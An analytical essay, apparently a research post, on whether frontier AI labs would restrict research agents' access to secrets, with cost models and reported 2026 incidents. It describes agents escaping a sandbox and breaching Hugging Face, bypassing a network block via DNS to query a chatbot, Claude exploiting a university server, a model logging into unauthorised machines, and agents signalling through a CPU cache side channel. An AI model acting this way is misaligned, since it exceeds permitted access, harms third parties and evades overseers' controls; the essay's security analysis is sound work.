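In NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report from November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company stored most of its code in a monorepo, a single repository that many projects share. Anyone with access could see the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The monorepo was so large and complicated that an intruder might once have given up searching it, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

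OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain model weights or other critical details of its models. The company therefore seems to combine a large shared area with some closed ones, and how close this comes to RAND's higher security levels depends on how much of the valuable work is in the closed areas.

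At least one OpenAI employee had connected Codex, a coding agent, to the company's GitHub repositories. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how the security company Hacktron took over that employee's account in July and used the connection to open a harmless pull request in the monorepo. Hacktron's researchers stopped without reading any source code.

GitHub's permissions apply to whole repositories, as Plumb explains, so an agent with read access to a monorepo can read every directory in it. A company can require a particular team to approve changes to a directory, but this does not stop anyone from reading it. To keep a secret from an agent that works in the monorepo, the company would have to move the secret elsewhere, as OpenAI says it has done with much of its most sensitive work.

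According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of an OpenAI policy post, OpenAI employees who use a model for internal work can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. This describes only what employees may do, so it does not show how many agents have all of these permissions at once.

One incident suggests that an agent's permissions follow the employee it works for. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying tasks in which a long-running internal model had previously misbehaved. In one replay, the model found that something it had been using was missing, and began logging in to other machines registered to its owner. It also tried to enter other employees' machines, but failed. OpenAI classed the incident as low-severity and said the model had no good reason to explore. A need-to-know rule would also have blocked access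 to any of the owner's machines that the task did not require.

OpenAI gives each persistent agent, which keeps running between requests, its own identity, along with a sandbox and automatic review of its actions. A separate identity lets a company give the agent less access than the employee who uses it. An agent that uses the employee's login usually gets all of that employee's access.

A criminal case from October 2026 shows a risk of in-house AI search. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by NDTV, he had also used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The allegations remain unproven. If they are true, the case is closer to the leak RAND warns about than RAND's own examples, because an employee used an internal assistant.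 But the documents concerned travel, not algorithms, and the engineer may have had permission to open them without the tool.

### Compartments for people

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because they expect open discussion to produce better ideas, according to NDTV. This openness also makes it easier for an intruder to learn a lot from a single break-in. In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's systems and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. In October 2026 the security company Cathedral Systems said it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records.

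Developers sometimes give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to models they have not announced. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and starts the names of Slack channels and documents with the level. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved in an evaluation may know which developer the model came from, what it can do and when the evaluation will take place. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows what it is.

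The same rule applies to METR's code. Its agents are public, and its core team shares the programs that analyse results. For each confidential evaluation, METR makes a copy of this code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. Only they can generate or read the model's output, and the evaluation platform blocks everyone else from the transcripts.

This arrangement probably reduces METR's productivity only a little. Each team starts with all the general code and works on one model, and it can usually finish without seeing another team's transcripts. The boundary follows a natural division of the work, which a boundary between a training recipe and its data would not. Some loss is still likely. If one team fixes a fault in its secret copy, someone has to transfer the fix to the shared version without revealing anything about the model. A team that sees strange behavior in a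 model also cannot ask colleagues outside the evaluation whether they have seen it too. METR does not estimate how much time its rules take. Projects at a frontier laboratory also depend on one another far more than separate evaluations do.

METR's list of easy mistakes includes telling someone that METR does *not* have access to something, because people can work out by elimination what it does have access to. An agent's permission system has the same problem, since telling the agent that a named file is off limits can reveal what another team is working on.

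OpenAI has applied need-to-know rules to outside researchers too. In November 2026 it announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as "embedded assessors" of its safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's rule that access depends on "what each evaluation needs". Access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved versions of models and discussions with the researchers responsible.

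Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, considers this too narrow. She told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the internal Slack. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

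Von Arx objects that employees point out what assessors have missed. An assessor can ask to speak to a particular engineer, but only after learning that the engineer knows something useful. An agent in a compartment would have the same difficulty. OpenAI's restrictions also depend on whose work they affect. Employees can give agents access to Slack, which human assessors cannot get. If assessors work slowly, OpenAI's own research is barely slowed, so its strictness towards them does not show that it would accept similar limits on its research agents.

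### Pauses after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks used an unknown software flaw to escape the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded with a series of restrictions and described several of them in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In the table, a frontier model is one of OpenAI's most advanced models, and Astra is the model it released in September.

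| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters with tools that could execute code or reach the internet | From July; OpenAI then reviewed each workload separately | The Hugging Face incident |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | To secure research environments and extend monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | To gather evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended |
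| Astra training and evaluation that did not meet new security rules | Until each workload moved to a more secure environment | Astra's possible ability to carry out critical cyberattacks |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their internal use | 11 days, until 1 October | A model in training had reached the internet |
| Live internet access during frontier training | No end date | Current safeguards are not good enough |

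OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the date the largest run restarted. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed internal use of its most advanced models as well as their training, so the September pause also affected employees' work.

The restriction in the first row is closest to a need-to-know rule. OpenAI took powerful tools away from research programs already using them, then fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code. It decided workload by workload what could resume. Some programs could continue under the new controls, but others needed changes first. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the new environments, so other research waited longer.

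OpenAI says that meeting the new standards took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It does not give the delay in days or separate the effect of losing tools from that of rebuilding the systems. A laboratory that planned its compartments in advance could avoid some of the rebuilding and would not have to stop so much work at once.

OpenAI said it had also assigned 25 per cent of its product engineers to find and fix weaknesses in its systems, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من الوصول إلى معلومات حساسة داخل "أوبن إيه آي"* (2026). NDTV dates this to August and calls them production engineers. The engineers used Codex to investigate possible weaknesses, reproduce them in isolated environments and prepare fixes for review, so agents did some of the work of securing the systems they would later use. The lost output depends on how long the engineers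 stayed on security and what they would otherwise have built.

Some of the changes from August should last. OpenAI reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account keeps whether or not a task needs them, and removed shared services that an attacker might use to move between systems. These changes are closer to permanent compartments than the pauses are, but their stated purpose was to stop agents from breaking out of research environments. They don't require the company to hide one team's training methods from another team's agents.

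Anthropic also accepted some interruptions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks during training, for several weeks. Such a pause delays the next model, but employees can still use existing models for coding and research. The pause therefore shows that Anthropic would delay some training for safety, but provides very little evidence about how its research agents would perform with less access.

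### A copy of the web in place of the internet

OpenAI's ban on live internet access has lasted longer than its pauses. As a substitute, the company built its models what it calls an "offline world", a searchable collection of saved web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer. They can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. The company says live access is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation".

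A saved collection of web pages could make up for some of the loss from removing web search, although it lacks pages that appeared after OpenAI made the copy. In training, OpenAI can choose exercises that the saved pages cover, but a research agent has to work on whatever problem the company has and may need a page that nobody saved. OpenAI's willingness to train agents offline is therefore weak evidence that it would make them do research offline. The company still lets employees connect models to the internet for internal work.

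Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describes how the September incident began. An agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, but the search tool it had as a substitute for direct internet access returned nothing useful. The agent tried to reach search engines directly, but the network blocked it. It then discovered that the system that translates website names into network addresses was forwarding requests outside the network, and used this to send questions to a public chatbot.

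Agents in the experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues often guessed at what they lacked, but OpenAI's agent found a way around the restriction. If a laboratory measured only task completion, the restriction could look harmless because the agent had bypassed it.

Anthropic had a similar case, according to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*. Claude had to carry out a scientific analysis with a tool on a university's website. When the tool returned an error, Claude found a weakness in the site and used it to run the calculation on the university's server. Anthropic said most of its incidents followed this pattern, in which a model met an obstacle and looked for a way around it. The company has also ended live internet access in all its internal tests. It said the cases it described caused minimal actual harm.

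Blocking such workarounds takes a lot of work and computing power because an isolated research system still needs some outside connections. OpenAI kept services for measuring experiments, logging activity and checking identities, then had teams of agents attack them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. The company fixed the flaws, tightened the network rules and, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), reserved substantial computing power to keep attacking its own defences.

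The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* matters especially for compartments because it describes agents on separate virtual machines that exchanged secrets without a network or a shared file. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and several can run on one physical computer. One agent removed selected data from the processor's cache, a small store of recently used information. The other timed how long the data took to reload, and read the pattern of fast and slow reloads as a message.

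The researchers had asked these agents to get around the defences. According to ynet, they also gave the agents technical information and, in most of the communication tests, suggested a channel or supplied a method. The experiment therefore shows that two compartments on the same processor may not be fully separate, but not that ordinary research agents would get around the defences unprompted. A laboratory could give its most sensitive compartments their own machines, but would then have less freedom to move spare computing power between projects. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler has said, without giving a figure, that cutting AI data centres off from outside networks would involve heavy overhead.

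### Wide access with monitoring

OpenAI has mostly kept access wide for the agents its employees use every day, and has added monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on isolation while it trains a model, and more on the model's own good behaviour and controls such as monitoring once employees start using it for practical work. It now monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools. OpenAI acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow model releases.

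Monitoring is also the only restriction for which OpenAI has published an overhead figure. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it checked, although this varied greatly between workloads. If a laboratory had a fixed amount of computing power for agents and monitoring combined, it would get about 17 per cent less work from its agents (1 − 1/1.2). The loss would be smaller if the agents spent much of their time waiting for experiments to finish, or if the laboratory could add processors.

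OpenAI has therefore been willing to use considerable computing power to monitor agents while leaving them with access to code, Slack and internal systems. This fits the experiments in which agents needed to search widely, but the company has not said that it chose monitoring for that reason. Monitoring also addresses dangers unrelated to secrets, such as an agent deleting data.

For algorithmic insights, monitoring is a much weaker substitute for compartments. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face incident through its new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to stop the attack. But an agent can send out a short description of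 a training method in seconds, and nobody can take it back after an alert.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In the September incident, the monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work as planned, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家. This shortens the shutdown, but not the time it takes the monitoring system to flag a problem and staff to confirm it.

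The pauses also interrupted research only temporarily, whereas compartments would slow it for as long as they remained in place. A laboratory that stops all work for 11 days loses 11 days of work and then resumes at its old speed. A permanent rule that slowed research by only 5 per cent would lose as much after 220 days, and the loss would keep growing. OpenAI's September pause was narrower than a full stop because it affected only the most capable models. A company might therefore accept a pause after a safety incident but reject a compartment rule that slowed daily work much less, especially if the rule protected against a theft that had not yet happened.

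## Whether laboratories would accept the loss

Laboratories have a strong competitive reason to refuse permanent compartments, even though they accepted temporary pauses in 2026. But their secrets are valuable, the lower levels of protection seem to reduce productivity only slightly, and an AI company can use its own models in places where other firms would have to work without AI models.

### Why they might refuse

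*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how to get AI companies to adopt stronger security, argues that companies in a race may treat security as a costly constraint that slows development. A company also has less reason to invest in security if it believes its rivals are not. The study cites former employees of frontier laboratories who described a lax approach to safety and security and attributed it to a wish not to slow progress.

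Restricting research agents would worsen this problem more than most security measures do. Guards and encryption mainly cost money, but restrictions on agents slow the research. If two laboratories are level and one slows its research by 10 per cent, it will be about five weeks behind after a year, even if nobody has tried to steal from either of them.

A laboratory loses ground to every competitor when its research slows, but theft loses it ground only to whoever gets the stolen material, because the laboratory can still use what was stolen. This weakens the argument that a faster laboratory may not keep its advantage because it is easier to steal from.

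Compartments also reduce productivity from the first day, while a theft may go unnoticed for years. Nothing goes missing when an employee describes a training method over the phone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND estimate that when an exploit developer finds an unknown software flaw, an average of 6.9 years passes before someone else makes it public. An intruder could use such a flaw for a long time before the company knew to look for it. A company that has never detected a theft may therefore decide that it doesn't need compartments, even though it may have missed thefts because its monitoring is poor.

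Theft is still a real risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a 2025 American indictment of a Chinese national who had worked for a large technology company. Prosecutors accused him of uploading its proprietary information and then leaving to start his own company. The RAND framework also assumes that the leading states can each mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind ISL4 is meant to stop.

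Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise that could have slowed its work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for developing potentially dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the new version drops that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

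That pledge was about stopping development, a much larger sacrifice than giving agents less access. Anthropic also paused some of its training in August, after the change. The new policy is therefore weak evidence that the company would reject a small permanent slowdown. It does suggest that how much a laboratory will give up depends on how far ahead it is. A laboratory in the lead can most easily accept the slowdown from compartments and has the most worth stealing, while one that is behind has good reasons to keep its agents' access open.

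### Why they might accept

The best commercial reason to accept compartments is the value of what they protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that theft could wipe out an advantage that took years and billions of dollars to build. In their story about Dr. Chen, the secret training recipe saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing.

Mitch and colleagues are not convinced that such stakes, together with companies' concern for their reputations, already give AI developers enough reason to protect themselves. The case for that view is that several laboratories have published security frameworks voluntarily, and the large ones have plenty of money and expertise. But the frameworks are not binding, laboratories promise different controls in them, and market incentives may be too weak to make a company defend itself against a hostile state.

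Some secrets give a company an advantage for only a few weeks before competitors discover them, while others stay valuable for years. The value of a company's best secret is therefore a good reason to restrict access to that secret, but not to everything else.

The second argument for acceptance is that a laboratory can adopt some restrictions with little disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that ISL1 and ISL2 impose a minimal burden and that many AI companies may already meet them. They expect ISL3 to cause noticeable inconvenience, but no more than security-conscious defence contractors already tolerate.

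This is probably right for most of the measures at those levels. Disk encryption, staff training and procedures for departing employees would hardly affect an agent. The exception is the need-to-know rule at ISL2, because an agent that lacks a fact may guess instead of asking for it. The rule could therefore slow research considerably at a laboratory whose agents do much of it, even though it hardly slows employees.

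The third argument is that a frontier laboratory could cut its network off from the internet and still use its own best model, because it can install the model inside. A bank that did the same would lose the best commercial coding agents unless it could persuade a vendor to install one on its network. Otherwise it would have to use a model whose weights are public. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an isolated network for a laboratory. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working out how a laboratory could reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level on RAND's scale for protecting AI systems. Under the draft, the company's network has no outside connections, but staff can still develop, train and use models on it, and AI models run research experiments in confined areas of it.

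A laboratory could put all its research on one isolated network and let agents read widely across teams inside it, much as Los Alamos did with its scientists. Agents would keep most of the search ability they seem to need.

But isolation would slow research in other ways. Under the draft standard, data from outside has to wait for automated screening and human review. Code that works directly with the most sensitive model weights needs testing and a digital signature before it can run, which would delay an agent that rewrites its training program many times a day. The limits on moving data out of the most protected areas may also make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative solution, in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical storage devices.

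Perimeter security around the whole company also does little to protect against insiders, who are a main reason for having compartments. The draft standard deals with them partly through five levels of vetting and monitoring, but its developers are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

Even organisations that have long placed strict limits on what each person can see find it hard to combine those limits with AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in intelligence agencies, a model that has learned from secret files might reveal them to someone who should not see them. "You don't feed it enough and then it can't do its job," one interviewee, Harding, told the magazine.

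### What RAND's experts agreed and disagreed on

The specialists who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were divided over measures that would significantly reduce productivity and collaboration. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit would justify the cost for a particular organisation.

The RAND report cannot settle whether laboratories would accept the loss, because it quantifies neither the burden of security nor the harm from theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the burden only in words, from "minimal" at the lower levels to, at ISL4 and ISL5, a fundamental change in how a company operates. They decline to estimate the harm from the theft of any particular insight and leave that judgment to companies.

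The group of specialists was also small, and most of them worked in security. Ten people attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten more contributed separately. The published breakdown lists four under security engineering, four under security leadership, three under human intelligence attacks, three under hardware security, and only one each under AI research and AI safety. Some had other areas of expertise, so more of them may have known how research teams work. Security specialists are a better source on whether a defence would stop a thief than on how much it would slow an experiment. However, one might expect them to play down the costs, which makes their agreement that the costs are high more persuasive.

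The workshop also took place before agents did most of the coding at companies such as Anthropic, so the specialists were probably thinking mainly about the effect on people. The cost could be quite different now.

Companies can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its model weights at the fourth level and its algorithmic insights at only the second, because it thinks the weights are more likely to be targeted. Laboratories may well find this attractive, because strong protection for weights should slow agents much less than strong protection for ideas would.

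### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how the cost of compartments might compare with the benefit. All the inputs are illustrative.

Suppose that agents do a share *f* of a laboratory's research, measured by how long people would take to do it, and that they do it *k* times as fast as people. People do the rest, and the two kinds of work follow one another. If a laboratory without agents has a speed of 1, then the laboratory's speed is

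1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If agents work 10 times as fast as people and do 60 per cent of the work, the laboratory is 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.17, times as fast as it would be with people alone. If compartments prevent agents from doing a fifth of their work and people do it instead, the agents' share falls to 48 per cent and the laboratory is only 1 / (0.52 + 0.048), or about 1.76, times as fast. It loses 19 per cent of its speed, so over a year it makes about 2.3 months' less progress than it would with open access.

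Suppose the laboratory would lose a six-month lead if a theft occurred. Compartments are then worthwhile if they reduce the probability of theft during the year by more than 38 percentage points (2.3 / 6).

| | Agents do 60% of the work | Agents do 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with open access | 2.17 | 5.26 |
| Speed with compartments | 1.76 | 2.84 |
| Speed lost | 19% | 46% |
| Progress lost in a year | 2.3 months | 5.5 months |
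| Reduction in the probability of theft needed to break even | 38 points | 92 points |

The loss is much larger in the second column because people are the bottleneck. When agents do 90 per cent of the work, the 10 per cent left to people already takes up more than half the time. Returning a fifth of the agents' work to people raises their share to 28 per cent, almost three times as much.

A reduction of 92 points is hardly possible, because theft would have to be almost certain without compartments and almost impossible with them. Restricting agents does little to stop insights from leaving through former employees, suppliers or conversation. Even 38 points is a lot to expect from one set of measures. On these assumptions, a company that considered only its own lead would probably refuse to accept the loss.

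### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people have to take over a fifth of the agents' work. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, hiding the other repositories reduced an agent's successes by about a quarter on new features but by only a tenth over all tasks. Instead of using people, a laboratory might give the blocked work to a second agent inside the right compartment, or let the first agent find a slower way to do it. The table shows results for some other assumptions, keeping the six-month lead and agents that start out 10 times as fast as people.

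| Effect of the compartments | Speed lost, agents do 60% | Speed lost, agents do 90% | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| People take over a fifth of the agents' work | 19% | 46% | 38 or 92 points |
| People take over a twentieth of it | 6% | 18% | 11 or 35 points |
| Agents keep all their work but do it a fifth more slowly | 3% | 11% | 6 or 21 points |
| People take over a fifth, and half the original time was spent waiting for experiments to run | 11% | 30% | 21 or 60 points |

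A laboratory could therefore accept somewhat slower agents much more easily than agents that have to hand work back to people. It would also lose much less by restricting access to only the few secrets that most agents never need.

The last row allows for limited computing power. A training run takes the same time whether an agent or a person started it, so the more time a laboratory spends waiting for its processors, the less it loses when its agents become less useful. If experiments are already delayed for weeks until a processor is free, the loss could be close to zero. But compartments could lengthen the queue if agents repeat experiments that have already failed elsewhere in the company.

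The value of *f* is also uncertain. If it is 26 per cent, the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads, returning a fifth of the agents' work to people would slow the laboratory by only about 6 per cent. But Claude also helps with work that it does not lead, so *f* is probably higher.

The six-month lead is only a guess. If a rival would discover the same technique within two months anyway, a laboratory would lose at most two months of lead to theft, and compartments that delay its work by 2.3 months would not be worthwhile even if they prevented every theft. If theft would lose it two years, compartments would need to reduce the probability of theft by only about 10 percentage points to make up for the delay when agents do 60 per cent of the work, or 23 points when they do 90 per cent.

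A laboratory's lead also shrinks without theft. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how a new AI capability tends to get cheaper to reproduce after a company demonstrates it, as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. The model is about keeping dangerous capabilities from untrustworthy groups, not about commercial leads, but the same trend reduces what a company gains by keeping an old technique secret. A laboratory could therefore open each compartment to all its agents once the technique inside is no longer far ahead of what others have.

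Finally, the calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. A stolen technique might help a hostile government or a criminal group to build a dangerous system, and the company would bear only a small part of the harm. If the harm to others were as bad as losing another 12 months, compartments would be worthwhile for society once they reduced the probability of theft by 13 or 31 percentage points, compared with 38 or 92 for the company alone. If they reduced it by 25 points when agents did 60 per cent of the work, society would gain, but the company would lose and so have no commercial reason to build them.

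This argument applies only to insights that would do harm if they spread. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that people strongly disagree about whether society is better off if general improvements in AI stay secret or become widely known. A technique that helps a model reason about medicine might do more good if it spread beyond the company.

### Laws and government contracts

A law could reduce the fear of falling behind by slowing every company at once. If two competing laboratories each lose 2.3 months a year, neither falls behind the other. Mitch and colleagues examined American security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to compare four approaches for AI, which they rated by their own judgement.

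| Approach | Companies it would cover | Security achieved | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | All developers of high-risk models | High | Heavy |
| Approval for selling to the federal government | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Moderate |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that join | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Developers that take part | Low | Light |

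Under the first approach, inspectors would visit companies, government hackers would test their defences, and a regulator could impose fines or suspend a company's operations. This approach would give companies the strongest reason to restrict their agents' access, because those that didn't would risk fines or suspension as well as the loss of a secret. But American laboratories would still lose ground to foreign ones that the law didn't cover. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could help competitors in countries such as China, and that small companies would find the rules hardest to afford.

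A need-to-know rule for agents would also be hard to enforce. An inspector can easily check whether a company has encrypted its disks, but would need detailed knowledge of the research to check that each agent can read only what its task requires. A regulator might therefore get better results by asking for a list of the most sensitive secrets and checking which agents can open them.

If government contracts required these restrictions, a laboratory that wanted the contracts would have to weigh the lost research time against the revenue. Mitch and colleagues expect such a scheme to have only moderate power, because developers could opt out if the requirements were too strict.

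### Help from the government and insurers

A government could also bear some of the loss. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations ranked ways of improving AI security. They put partnerships between government and AI companies sixth in importance, partly because some protections go beyond what any one company could achieve or justify commercially. A national strategy for deterring theft came first, and rules for managing AI agents' permissions came third.

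Some of the people who wrote the agenda disclose that they could profit from it. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories, and another co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing agents. RAND had independent reviewers check whether those interests had influenced the recommendations. The conflict of interest matters more for the choice of what to buy than for the claim that companies will underinvest, because that claim follows from the harm that theft does to others.

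Classified intelligence about planned attacks could show a company that theft is more likely than it thought, which would strengthen the case for compartments. Successful deterrence would weaken that case by making theft less likely. Public money could pay for shielded buildings and staff vetting, but it would not make up for the months researchers lose unless it also paid for something that speeds up research, such as more computing power.

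IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a national sprint to reach SL5, the strictest level of protection. A government could go further and run an AI project itself, with its own secure buildings, computers and legal powers. But AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting model weights, thinks such a project would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China.

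Insurance seems less promising. An insurer could offer a lower premium to a laboratory that restricted its agents, but it would first need to estimate how likely theft is and how much it would cost, and RAND's specialists produced neither figure. The laboratory might also never discover the theft, and so could not make a claim. A payment would not restore a lost lead. Insurance could also make a laboratory less careful, unless the policy required particular protections.

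### A common standard that companies can switch on later

If laboratories agreed on a standard, each would have some assurance that the others were accepting the same delays. The SL5 Task Force is trying to write one with the companies' help. Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic for their contributions, but say this does not imply endorsement. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists plans to turn the work into voluntary industry standards and to find cheaper designs. According to the page, the team is already building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories. The companies' involvement shows that they want to know how they could reach SL5, but does not commit them to doing so.

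Existing data centre standards are not an easy substitute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that monitoring methods from ordinary business computing may not handle the volume of data in AI systems. It also notes that deciding to shut down a system to contain an attack is harder when the lost computing time is so valuable.

The task force wants laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so it does not ask them to accept the full loss now. The first version of the standard therefore concentrates on preparations that take years, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware. A laboratory could spend money on these without slowing its agents, which makes the plan much easier to accept than compartments that take effect at once.

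But waiting makes the eventual loss larger. The task force's main example of a laboratory that needs SL5 is one close to fully automating its research. In the simple model, restrictions slow research the most at that point. Theft could also do the most damage then, so a laboratory might still decide to switch. But its managers would be choosing between a large, immediate slowdown and a risk they could not measure, and switching would not undo any thefts that had already happened.

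A laboratory could make that choice easier by running one project under the full rules now and a similar project with open access. It could then fix the worst problems while delays were still tolerable. It would also find out how much research it loses to the restrictions, which it cannot learn from RAND's specialists or the simple model.
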